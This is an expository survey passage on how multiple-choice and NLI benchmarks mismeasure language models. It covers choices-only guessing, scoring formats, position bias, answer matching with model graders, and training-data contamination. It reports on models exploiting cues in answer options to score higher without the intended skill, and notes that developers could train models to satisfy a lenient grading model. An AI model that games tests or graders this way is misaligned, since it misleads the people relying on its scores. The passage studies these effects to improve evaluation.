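Current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers some idea of how they choose. In 2025, Balepur and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning helped less when the question was missing, significantly raising accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with more than two thirds when the models saw the complete item. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer added little.

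They then read 180 explanations that three of the models had given for ARC items, half of them for right answers, and sorted the strategies:

- recalling facts about an option
- rejecting options that contain a false statement, such as that spiders eat grass
- looking for a pattern, such as three non-renewable resources and one renewable one
- guessing the missing question
- using a superficial cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

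They argue that only the last strategy bypasses what the test is meant to measure, and on ARC it appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

This supports the view that high choices-only accuracy can reflect a skill. A model can infer from the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium that the question is about renewable resources only if it can identify which of them are renewable, which is what the question tests. Pupils who know part of the material guess in the same way. If choices-only accuracy does reflect this skill, it partly measures the same science knowledge as the full test, and subtracting it from the full score would remove correct answers based on that knowledge as well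 as lucky guesses.

The 83% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the guessed question may result from the choice rather than cause it. Suppose a model picks trees because they stand out, and only then thinks of a question that trees would answer. It will probably come up with the one about renewable resources, which matches the original. If it picks aluminium, its question will be about metals and cannot match. Matches would therefore be common among right answers and rare among wrong ones even if the model always chose first. In the explanation quoted above, the model looked for the odd one out first, then used the imagined question to decide between two candidates.

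Models seem unable to reconstruct most of the hidden questions. *From Small to Large* (2026), which tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks, reports that the strongest could reconstruct about 25% of the questions from their four options. Models with higher reconstruction rates also had higher multiple-choice accuracy, but the paper notes that this may be because easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

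A more basic problem is that a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. The models usually chose the same option with and without written reasoning. In more than 90% of cases, GPT-5 correctly identified from the reasoning which option a model had picked. When the researchers tampered with 42 items, for example by replacing an option with "banana" or printing the right answer twice, the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

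These checks would catch reasoning unrelated to the answer, but not a model that slightly favoured longer options and then found a plausible argument for one, since its reasoning would still agree with its choice. A banana among three statements about ecology is also much easier to notice than a small difference in style. Balepur and colleagues call the explanations "soft evidence", and they cannot rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, though no guess repeated the original wording exactly.

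Explanations are still useful for finding faulty items. In one ARC question about what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model again chose the odd one out, which was now the glass bottle, and was wrong.

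### What models do when they can see the question

A model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it has the whole item. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the equivalent claim for natural language inference. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, and it scored 91% with the premise and hypothesis and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then collected items that a simple system had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from cues in the wording, and rewrote the premises to change the correct label, as in a contrast set.

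One hypothesis states that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox through a green field, so the label is contradiction. Editing the premise so that the ox is carrying her through the Sahara changes the label to entailment.

RoBERTa labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items correctly. On another 300 items, which ask whether a new piece of information makes a statement more or less likely, it scored about 75%. It was therefore using the premise most of the time, even though its training data was full of artefacts. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is only a warning sign. Artefacts may still have affected some answers, since accuracy was 18 points lower than on the ordinary test and only 42% on items edited from neutral to entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*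 covers more tasks and finds that whether models rely on such cues depends on the task and the dataset.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the idea to multiple-choice tests. They looked for pairs of existing questions in which the right answer to each was a wrong option in the other. For example, one question might have "the sun" as its answer and "the rain" as a wrong option, and the other the reverse. They then gave both questions just those two options. Anyone who chooses from the options alone will pick the same one twice and score 50%.

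To find as many pairs as possible, they treated 7,611 questions from six datasets, including ARC, as points in a network and linked any two that could be paired. An algorithm then selected the largest set of links in which no question appeared twice. This gave 820 questions without anyone having to write new ones.

If a model ranked where it did because of cues in the options, it should fall behind on these pairs, but none of the twelve models did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 with five examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models allow 66 two-way comparisons, so only about three or four were reversed. The experiment is good evidence that cues do not decide which model comes out ahead. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because a cue that helped every model equally would raise all the scores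 without changing the ranking.

Harder tests may be more vulnerable to this shortcut. In the 2025 study, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored barely higher on SuperGPQA with the question than without it when they had to answer immediately, so much of their score with the question could have come from the options. Seeing the question helped noticeably more when they reasoned first.

### The BenchMarker audit

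Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tried to separate harmful cues from harmless guesses item by item. BenchMarker is a set of programs that use language models to look for faults in multiple-choice tests, including test items that are available online and breaches of 19 rules that educators follow when they write questions. It counts an item as having a shortcut if two things are true:

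1. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) choose the right option by majority vote without the question.
2. The question that they guess does not match the original, according to a language model acting as judge.

This is narrower than the usual meaning of a shortcut, because an item passes if the models guess its question, even if it contains other cues. The judge also accepts a guess that differs from the original question if someone who could answer one could probably answer the other.

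Balepur and colleagues ran the audit on up to 1,000 items from each of twelve benchmarks. The table gives the share of items the models solved from the options alone and the share that still counted as shortcuts after the check on the guessed question.

| Benchmark | Solved from the options | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
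| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| OpenBookQA | 51% | 21% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22% | 20% |

The fall is steepest for TruthfulQA, from 83% to 6%. Its options are mostly full statements about one popular belief, from which the question is easy to guess. In AQuA the options are mostly bare numbers, which reveal little about the question, and the figure barely changes. (The 83% has nothing to do with the 83% that Chandak and colleagues measured on the two-option version of TruthfulQA.)

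The judge, GPT-5, agreed with a human annotator on 82% of 271 items about whether the guessed question matched. Always reporting no shortcut would have matched the annotator 64% of the time. Two people agreed on 84% of a smaller sample, so the judge did about as well as a second person. But even a modest error rate matters when the final figure is as low as 6%. If the judge had wrongly accepted a tenth of the TruthfulQA guesses it let through, the true figure would be about 14%.

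Neither the judge nor the annotators checked whether a model had used its guessed question to choose an option. Under BenchMarker's instructions, the models select an option first and then guess the question. A model could therefore pick an option because of its length and invent a suitable question afterwards, and the item would pass as harmless.

When Balepur and colleagues removed the shortcut items, the ranking of ten models did not change, and GPT-5's average accuracy went from 87.8% to 87.7%. This was to be expected, since they removed only about 12% of the items and the models' averages varied widely, from 53% to 88%. But removing items that broke two or more writing rules moved some models by up to two places, more than removing random items did.

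The audit also compared accuracy on shortcut items and other items when the models could see the question. Averaged over the twelve benchmarks, they scored 73% on shortcut items and 77% on the rest. If the models had been exploiting the shortcuts, they would probably have scored higher on the shortcut items. But shortcut items are by definition those whose questions the models failed to guess, so the questions may be more unusual and harder, which could have hidden any benefit from the shortcuts.

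### A lower bound or an overestimate

Chandak and colleagues call their choices-only figures a lower bound, and Balepur and colleagues argue in both of their later papers that such figures overstate the problem, but the two groups are measuring different things.

Chandak and colleagues ask how well one can tell right options from wrong ones without the question. The theoretical limit depends on *d*, the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. For a single option that is equally likely to be right or wrong, the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*)/2, so if a classifier gets 70%, *d* must be at least 0.4. Every measured accuracy is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, because a better classifier might score higher. The 39% on MMLU could therefore rise with a larger model or more training.

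The bound reflects anything that helps a model choose the right option, including knowledge of the subject. A system that knows some biology can reject "Spiders eat grass" whatever the question is. Balepur and colleagues want to count faulty items, so for them an item solved this way is a false alarm. A test could have a choices-only accuracy of 55% and still have few faulty items if knowledge of the subject were often enough to identify the right option.

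BenchMarker's figures, by contrast, are probably too low. One reason is that a model may guess the question only after choosing an option. Another is that BenchMarker passes any item whose question can be guessed, even if the item's style also gives away the answer. TruthfulQA probably has such items. DeBERTa is unlikely to be good at inferring hidden questions, yet it learned to pick the true answer in the two-option version about as well as Qwen did, which suggests that true answers are worded differently from false ones. The share of TruthfulQA items with a usable cue is therefore probably well above 6%, although nobody has shown that current models need the cue when they can read the question.

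### Revised tests with new faults

Attempts to repair some of these benchmarks have had side effects. The ten models in the audit averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be harder. But according to BenchMarker's judges, the share of items with implausible wrong options also rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it gives off certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one of the added options is "does not change". A model that picks it is marked wrong for a correct answer, so part of the drop in scores doesn't reflect what the models know. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately with people about writing faults.

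GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag items that its makers considered sound. BenchMarker found that the share of items with several correct endings fell from 18% in HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag, and the share with endings of unequal length fell from 52% to 43%, but the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. GoldenSwag's makers also reported that models found it harder than in HellaSwag to choose the right ending without the beginning of the text. This was true for models that were given the endings in a prompt, but a model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned on the endings scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The selection had therefore removed cues that prompted models use but kept, or even concentrated, cues that a model can learn through training.

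*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes several attempts to remove such cues from legal questions, none of which brought choices-only accuracy down to chance. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new wrong options and a second model checked that they were wrong. Without the question, Sonnet then picked the right option in 38.1% of 113 items, up from 27.4% with the human-written options. With so few items the difference could be partly luck, but the paper sensibly advises against using a model to write options for a test that will rank models of the same family.

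Another attempt used the right answers to other legal questions as wrong options, so that every option would be real law. Answers chosen for their similarity to the question also resembled one another, so the right answer stood out. Choosing answers similar to the right one reversed the artefact by making the right answer the option most like the others. Adversarial NLI used several rounds of data collection to avoid this problem.

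## How the answer format changes a science score

Researchers can make a multiple-choice test harder or easier by rewriting the options. They can also do it by changing only the format, meaning how a model receives the questions and options or how it gives its answer. On ARC's Challenge Set, a change in format can move the same model's score by almost 30 points.

### Options scored separately or together

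A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so researchers can have it pick an option without generating text. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) describes two ways to do this. In separate scoring, researchers give the model the question without the list of options, calculate the probability of each option as a continuation, and count the most probable one as the model's answer. In joint scoring, they give the model the question and all the options, lettered A to D, and count the most probable letter as its answer.

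Borchmann's example is the question "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as one option. "Puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if they include a horse. In separate scoring, the model doesn't see the other animals, so the result depends on how natural "puppy" sounds after the question. Other questions don't have this problem. For example, anyone asked which item contains only a solution can reject a jar of pickles without knowing the alternatives.

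Separate scoring also puts long or unusual options at a disadvantage. "Whirlpool bath" is a rarer phrase than "bathtub" and may lose to it even when it is right. For ARC's Challenge Set, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, recommend correcting for this:

score = ln [P(option given the question) / P(option without the question)]

This is the same pointwise mutual information that ARC's association solver used, calculated from a language model's probabilities instead of word counts.

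Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort ARC's questions and estimated that 31% of the Challenge Set can hardly be answered from one option alone, compared with 21% of the Easy Set. When he switched from separate to joint scoring, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on the Challenge Set rose from 64% to 93%. Those questions probably don't explain the whole difference, because a model that guessed on them and answered all the others correctly would score about 77% (0.69 + 0.31 × 0.25), not 64%. With separate scoring, the model probably also loses points on questions like the one about pickles, because the most natural wording isn't always the right answer. Joint scoring lets the model use any cues in the options, so the 93% may be slightly too high.

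After the switch, scores rose more on the Challenge Set than on the Easy Set, and the gap between the two shrank by a factor of up to six. Much of the Challenge Set's apparent difficulty for these models therefore came from the scoring procedure.

### Progress between model generations

Several developers switched from separate to joint scoring between model generations. Their reports rarely stated the procedure, so Borchmann ran the models both ways and checked which result matched the published score. The table shows three pairs of models.

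| Earlier and later model | Published scores | Both scored separately | Both scored jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B | 57.4%, 92.9% | 57.4%, 64.2% | 79.6%, 91.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7%, 91.3% | 59.9%, 70.7% | 83.3%, 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 67B, DeepSeek V2 | 59.0%, 92.4% | 60.1%, 70.3% | 84.6%, 92.2% |

The published scores rose by more than 30 points in each pair, but the gain was only 7 to 12 points when both models were scored with the same procedure. Even those gains may be slightly too high for Mixtral and DeepSeek, because the later models had 25 example questions in the prompt and the earlier ones had none. The models still improved. Llama's error rate, for example, fell from 20.4% to 8.7% with joint scoring.

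Borchmann calls these changes silent, which is not entirely fair to Meta. Meta states in its evaluation notes for Llama 3.1, *eval details*, that the prompt for ARC's Challenge Set contains all the choices. But Gu and colleagues found results from both procedures under the same name, "25-shot ARC-Challenge", so a reader who saw only the scores could easily miss the change. Llama 3 8B scored 78.6% in Meta's figures and 60.2% on a public leaderboard that scored each choice separately. Its lead over Llama 2 13B was 11 points in Meta's figures and less than a point on the leaderboard.

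Researchers still score options separately because weak models cannot handle seeing them together. Of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested, the eight weakest scored close to chance on the Challenge Set when shown the options together, but above chance when the options were scored separately. OLMo-7B-0424 began to handle lettered options on MMLU only after training on about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before then, it would have seemed from joint scoring to have learned nothing about the subjects. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend running both procedures and reporting the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later model in the same series, does this.

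Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that HELM now has models write out the letter of their answer because many companies do not give outsiders access to their models' probabilities.

The scoring procedure has also affected conclusions about other abilities. On SIQA, a test about everyday social situations, Borchmann found that joint scoring raised accuracy by up to 24 points and left the best models about 5 points below people. Researchers had earlier cited a much larger gap as a sign that language models lack social intelligence. On OpenBookQA, joint scoring raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 48% to 89%, and Qwen 2.5 72B reached 96%, above the human score of 92%.

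### The position of the right answer

Joint scoring solves the problem with the puppy but allows a model to favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by giving models all of MMLU four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. A model that ignored position would score about the same each time. The table shows the difference in points between each model's best and worst position.

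| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model was by far the most sensitive, especially when given five solved examples, perhaps because the correct answer letters in those examples were unevenly distributed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually reduced sensitivity, but with five examples it made GPT-5.2 more sensitive. Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are barely affected, but they tested only two, both from DeepSeek. Sensitivity can also be greater in other languages. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, GPT-5.2's difference was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

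A single figure like this does not show how many answers depend on position. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once at every letter. If a model always picks the same option, its answers land once on each letter and cancel out. Any unevenness in the letters it chooses must come from questions on which it changed its mind:

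unevenness = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order of the options. The skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. The unevenness is the flip rate times the skew. Suppose a model's choice changes on 20 of 100 four-option questions, and 40% of its answers to those 20 are A, with 20% for each other letter. The skew is about 0.087, so the unevenness is 0.2 × 0.087, or about 0.017. A model whose choice changes on only 10 questions, but whose skew towards A is twice as large, has the same unevenness.

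The usual corrections for the effects of option order fix different things. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between the best and worst letter for the right answer. Dividing each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter cut this gap to 9.6 points but left the flip rate unchanged. Asking each question again with the options reversed, and multiplying each option's two probabilities, cut the gap to 8.2 points and also lowered the flip rate. This second method raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that a model got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points, so some of the added consistency came from settling on a wrong answer.

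The 16.7-point figure is probably too high for current models that reason first, because the models in this experiment had to answer immediately and many date from 2024. Accurate models also changed their answers much less often.

A model's preference for one answer letter is a shortcut only if it raises the model's score. The preference gains little when right answers are spread evenly across the letters, but language models do not spread them evenly when they write the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it examined put too few right answers at D, and that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B. A model that also prefers B when it answers could gain points on a test written by one of these models, unless someone shuffles the options.

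Stray characters in a prompt can change a model's score. Romanou and colleagues added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and the worst variant lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 0.8 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.9 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6. Across all the kinds of change they tested, a single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

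A fair comparison of scores with and without answer options has to allow for lucky guesses, as in the rescaling of choices-only scores. A model that can answer half of a set of four-option questions without seeing the options, and guesses on the rest, should score 62.5%. If it scores 80%, the options have added another 17.5 points by helping it eliminate wrong answers, recognize the right one or pick up cues in the wording.

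Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, used this measure on 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They found that multiple-choice scores were a good guide to performance without options if a model had to reason before seeing the options. Large models that could reason with the options in view scored significantly higher than they did without options. Replacing an option with "none of the above", which was correct for a quarter of the questions on a four-option test, reduced this advantage. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce it, and sometimes increased it.

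### Answer matching

Removing the options altogether prevents a model from using them, but someone then has to grade free-form answers. For the question about what a barometer measures, a string comparison like SQuAD's exact match would reject "atmospheric pressure" if the reference answer is "pressure". Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching:

1. The model receives only the question and writes an answer.
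2. A second model receives the question, the answer and the reference answer.
3. The second model decides whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question.

Answer matching does not require the second model to solve the question, unlike the common practice of asking a model to judge an answer without a reference.

Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π:

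π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two graders each mark half of the answers correct, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives a π of 0.8. The table shows how well several ways of testing Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program's verdicts on the model's free-form answers.

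| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model labels each option true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Options scored separately by probability | 0.07 |

The π of 0.26 means that choosing the right option was a poor sign that the model could produce the right answer to the same problem. It does not mean that the multiple-choice answers were graded badly. In 85% of the cases where the two formats disagreed, the model chose correctly but could not produce the answer without options. Guessing alone would not cause this much disagreement. The model answered about 52% of the problems correctly without options. If it had chosen correctly on all of those and guessed among four options on the rest, π would have been about 0.75.

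MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, have answers in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues graded 800 model answers by hand. Recent models that graded with the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two people agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple choice and judging without a reference matched the human grades much less well. The human graders also compared each answer with the reference, so this is good evidence that models can make that comparison, but it doesn't test whether the reference answers are right.

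Removing the options also changed the rankings. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably, while small commercial models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies train the commercial models mainly for conversation, where nobody supplies options. Balepur and Rudinger found that rankings stayed much the same on pairs of questions designed to defeat choices-only guessing, but their models could still see the options, so the two findings are compatible. Answer matching also left more room for improvement. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model reached about 60%.

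The method cost no more than multiple choice for the 17 models compared. When given options, models tended to solve the question first and then try again if their answer was not listed, which made their responses longer.

### Questions that need their options

Answer matching cannot be used on every question. "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" cannot be answered without the list of options, and many other questions have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions for such reasons, and the rest were more often about science and mathematics. A lower score after this filtering therefore comes from a different selection of questions than the original test used. Writing more specific questions, or listing several acceptable answers, would allow some of the dropped questions to be kept.

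The other weakness is that a model has to grade the answers. Chandak and colleagues found that three graders produced very similar rankings, with no sign that they favoured their own answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro as graders of chatbots' answers to questions about the news. The chatbots scored 86.9% with five options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. The choice of grader changed the score by less than a point, compared with 16 to 17 points for the choice of format.

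However, Chandak and colleagues tested the grading model only on ordinary answers, not on ones meant to mislead it, such as vague answers or several answers at once. Developers who want a high score have a reason to train for whatever the grading model accepts. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only with the grading model attracts suspicion.

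### Medical questions in 2026

*From Small to Large*, a November 2026 study of twelve models on four medical benchmarks, found that current models still score much higher when they are given answer options. Removing the options from three of the benchmarks, a total of 2,576 questions, lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. The study left PubMedQA out of this test because its answers are always "yes", "no" or "maybe". Every model lost at least about 24 points. Google's medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

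A model that can answer 50.9% of four-option questions without seeing the options should score about 63% with them if it guesses on the rest. The other 19 points or so of the 31-point drop must have other causes. One is that recognising the right diagnosis on a list requires some medical knowledge, but less than thinking of it unaided. Another is that some questions make no sense without their options, such as one that asks for the true statement about a child's molar. The study kept all 2,576 questions, including these, so the drop overstates how much the models depend on options when a question can be answered without them.

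Grading errors probably explain little of the drop. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

The study also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model led by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, and the gap was wider without options in all six pairs. Multiple choice therefore makes small models look closer to large ones than they are, which matters to a hospital that can run only a small model on its own computers. Random guessing can account for the difference. With four options, a model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions it cannot answer right, which shrinks any gap by a quarter. A gap of 13.4 points would become 10.05, almost exactly the 10.1 the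 study found, so the result does not show that small models are better at exploiting options.

Given only the answer options, the weakest model reconstructed 9.3% of the questions and the strongest about 25%. Across the twelve models, accuracy with options was 88.4% on questions that a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Without options, the figures were 62.9% and 48.4%. A model might reconstruct a question because the question was in its training data or because the options make the subject obvious, and this test does not separate the two causes. Either way, the high multiple-choice scores do not depend mainly on these questions, since accuracy on the others was almost as high.

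A second medical study, *ROUNDS* (2026), found a smaller loss. The average accuracy of seven models fell from 76.9% with options to 57.0% without them. One of the models, GPT-5 mini, scored 100% on a private set of skin cases with options, but 84.8% when it had to name the diagnosis without them.

Answer options do not always help a model. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six difficult patient cases, both with and without options. Of the 42 pairs of results, 16 differed, and in 10 of those the model passed only without options. Six of the 10 came from a single case about the cervical spine, so this is weak evidence that free answers are easier, but it does show that options can either help or hurt. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared the formats on a test about what people believe other people believe. Models that reasoned at length did substantially better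 without options, apparently because they had been looking for arguments for each option instead of working through the story. Without such reasoning, Qwen3-8B did worse when the options were removed, falling from 55.7% to 51.0%.

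## Shortcuts or memorised test items in current language models

A language model that picks the right answer when part of the question is missing may have used a cue in the remaining text. The item may also have been in its training data, since most benchmarks have been on the web for years and developers train language models on much of the web. The presence of test items in training data is called contamination.

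Suppose an NLI item has the premise "The committee published its report in March" and the hypothesis "The committee never published a report". Deleting the nouns leaves "The published its in" and "The never published a". A person can hardly tell what the sentences were about. A model might still label the pair a contradiction because crowdworkers often use "never" when writing contradictions, or because the fragments match an item it has memorised along with its label.

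The two explanations make different predictions. If the model relies on memory, the damage should lower its accuracy less on items in the training data than on other items, and accuracy on brand-new items should fall sharply. If it relies on cues, the damage should lower accuracy less on items that a system can solve from the hypothesis alone, whether or not the model has seen them. New items written in the same style should then show the same pattern as the old ones, and deleting the words that carry the cues should remove the difference in accuracy.

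### How much of a score survives

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested these predictions on eight language models and several older systems fine-tuned for the task. They deleted whole classes of words, such as all nouns or all verbs, or shuffled the word order. They mainly compared MultiNLI (MNLI) with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose writers had to fool a model that had already learned the usual cues.

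Systems start from different scores, so the researchers calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the intact items, s_pert is accuracy on the damaged ones, and c is the chance level. Suppose a model scores 90% on intact items and 73% on damaged ones, with three possible labels, so chance is 33.3%. R is then 100 × 39.7/56.7, or about 70. R is 100 if the damage does not change accuracy and 0 if accuracy falls to chance.

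Damaged text also pushes many models towards a single label. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to at least 96% of the items in MNLI and in the first of ANLI's three rounds. Such a model scores close to chance even if it still scores "contradiction" slightly higher on real contradictions than on other items. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all items before picking the highest. Suppose the averages are 20 for entailment, 70 for neutral and 10 for contradiction, and one item gets 15, 60 and 25. The uncorrected answer is neutral, but after subtraction the scores are −5, −10 and +15, so the corrected answer is contradiction. The correction doesn't use the correct answers, and it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI without nouns from 22% to 49%.

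### MNLI and ANLI without their nouns

The table gives R for the eight language models and RoBERTa. Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 3 do not return label scores, so their figures are uncorrected.

| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% | – | – |
| Olmo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 52% | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 52% | 2% |
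| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 46% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 46% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 32% | 18% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | – | – |

The systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two Olmo models show. RoBERTa's result is hard to explain by memory, because it was trained on MNLI's training items and never saw the test items. Results on RTE, another NLI dataset, also suggest that memory is not the explanation. RTE has been public for longer than MNLI, but a classifier that sees only its hypotheses does no better than chance. Without nouns, the four open models kept 29–40% of their above-chance performance on RTE, compared with 47–70% on MNLI.

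Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Its MNLI figure is ordinary, but its 38% on ANLI is unusual. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral Large 3 kept only about 1.6 times as much. Grok answered only 400 items per task, so its MNLI result has a sampling error of about five points of accuracy, or 13 points of R. Reasoning may help a model work out the missing nouns from the rest of a long premise, but results from one model are not enough to establish this.

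### Looking for the test items in training data

Olmo's developers publish its training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for the test items. They looked for exact matches to two runs of 13 consecutive words from each premise and each hypothesis. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% of MNLI's. The ANLI matches are explained by the premises in these rounds coming from Wikipedia. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses specially for the tests, and only 1–4% of the long ones in either dataset appeared in the training data. If familiar text protected a model from the damage, scores should have fallen less on ANLI than on MNLI, but they fell more.

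They also compared items whose premise was in the data with the rest. Four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage gave 80 comparisons. Seven showed a statistically reliable difference, where about four would be expected by chance, and the seven differences were not all in the same direction. This is limited evidence against memorisation, because a model that has read a Wikipedia sentence has not necessarily seen the hypothesis or the label, and too few hypotheses were found in the data to make the same comparison for them. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the search also covered another developer's data.

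Another check for memorisation does not require access to the training data. The researchers hid one word of an item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. The model restored the exact word in 43–70% of the sentence-pair items, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When the researchers hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, with 29% for MNLI and 27–34% for the three rounds of ANLI. These similar rates give no sign that Qwen had memorised MNLI in particular.

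### 368 new items

The best evidence comes from items that did not exist when the models were trained. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two models that were not being tested, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote hypotheses for them in two styles, one following MNLI's original instructions and examples and the other avoiding the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only the items on which every label matched the intended answer. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid the cues, and 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

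A simple classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items and 41.9% of the others right without seeing the premise, so the instructions had removed most but not all of the cues. The eight models scored 93–100% on both styles when given the complete items.

| New items | R, no nouns | R, only nouns and verbs left |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI style | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Without the known cues | 37–57% | 62–74% |

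When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items, about as much as on MNLI itself. Memory of the items cannot explain this result. When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. That condition removes words like "not", "no" and "never", which are the strongest cues in MNLI's hypotheses.

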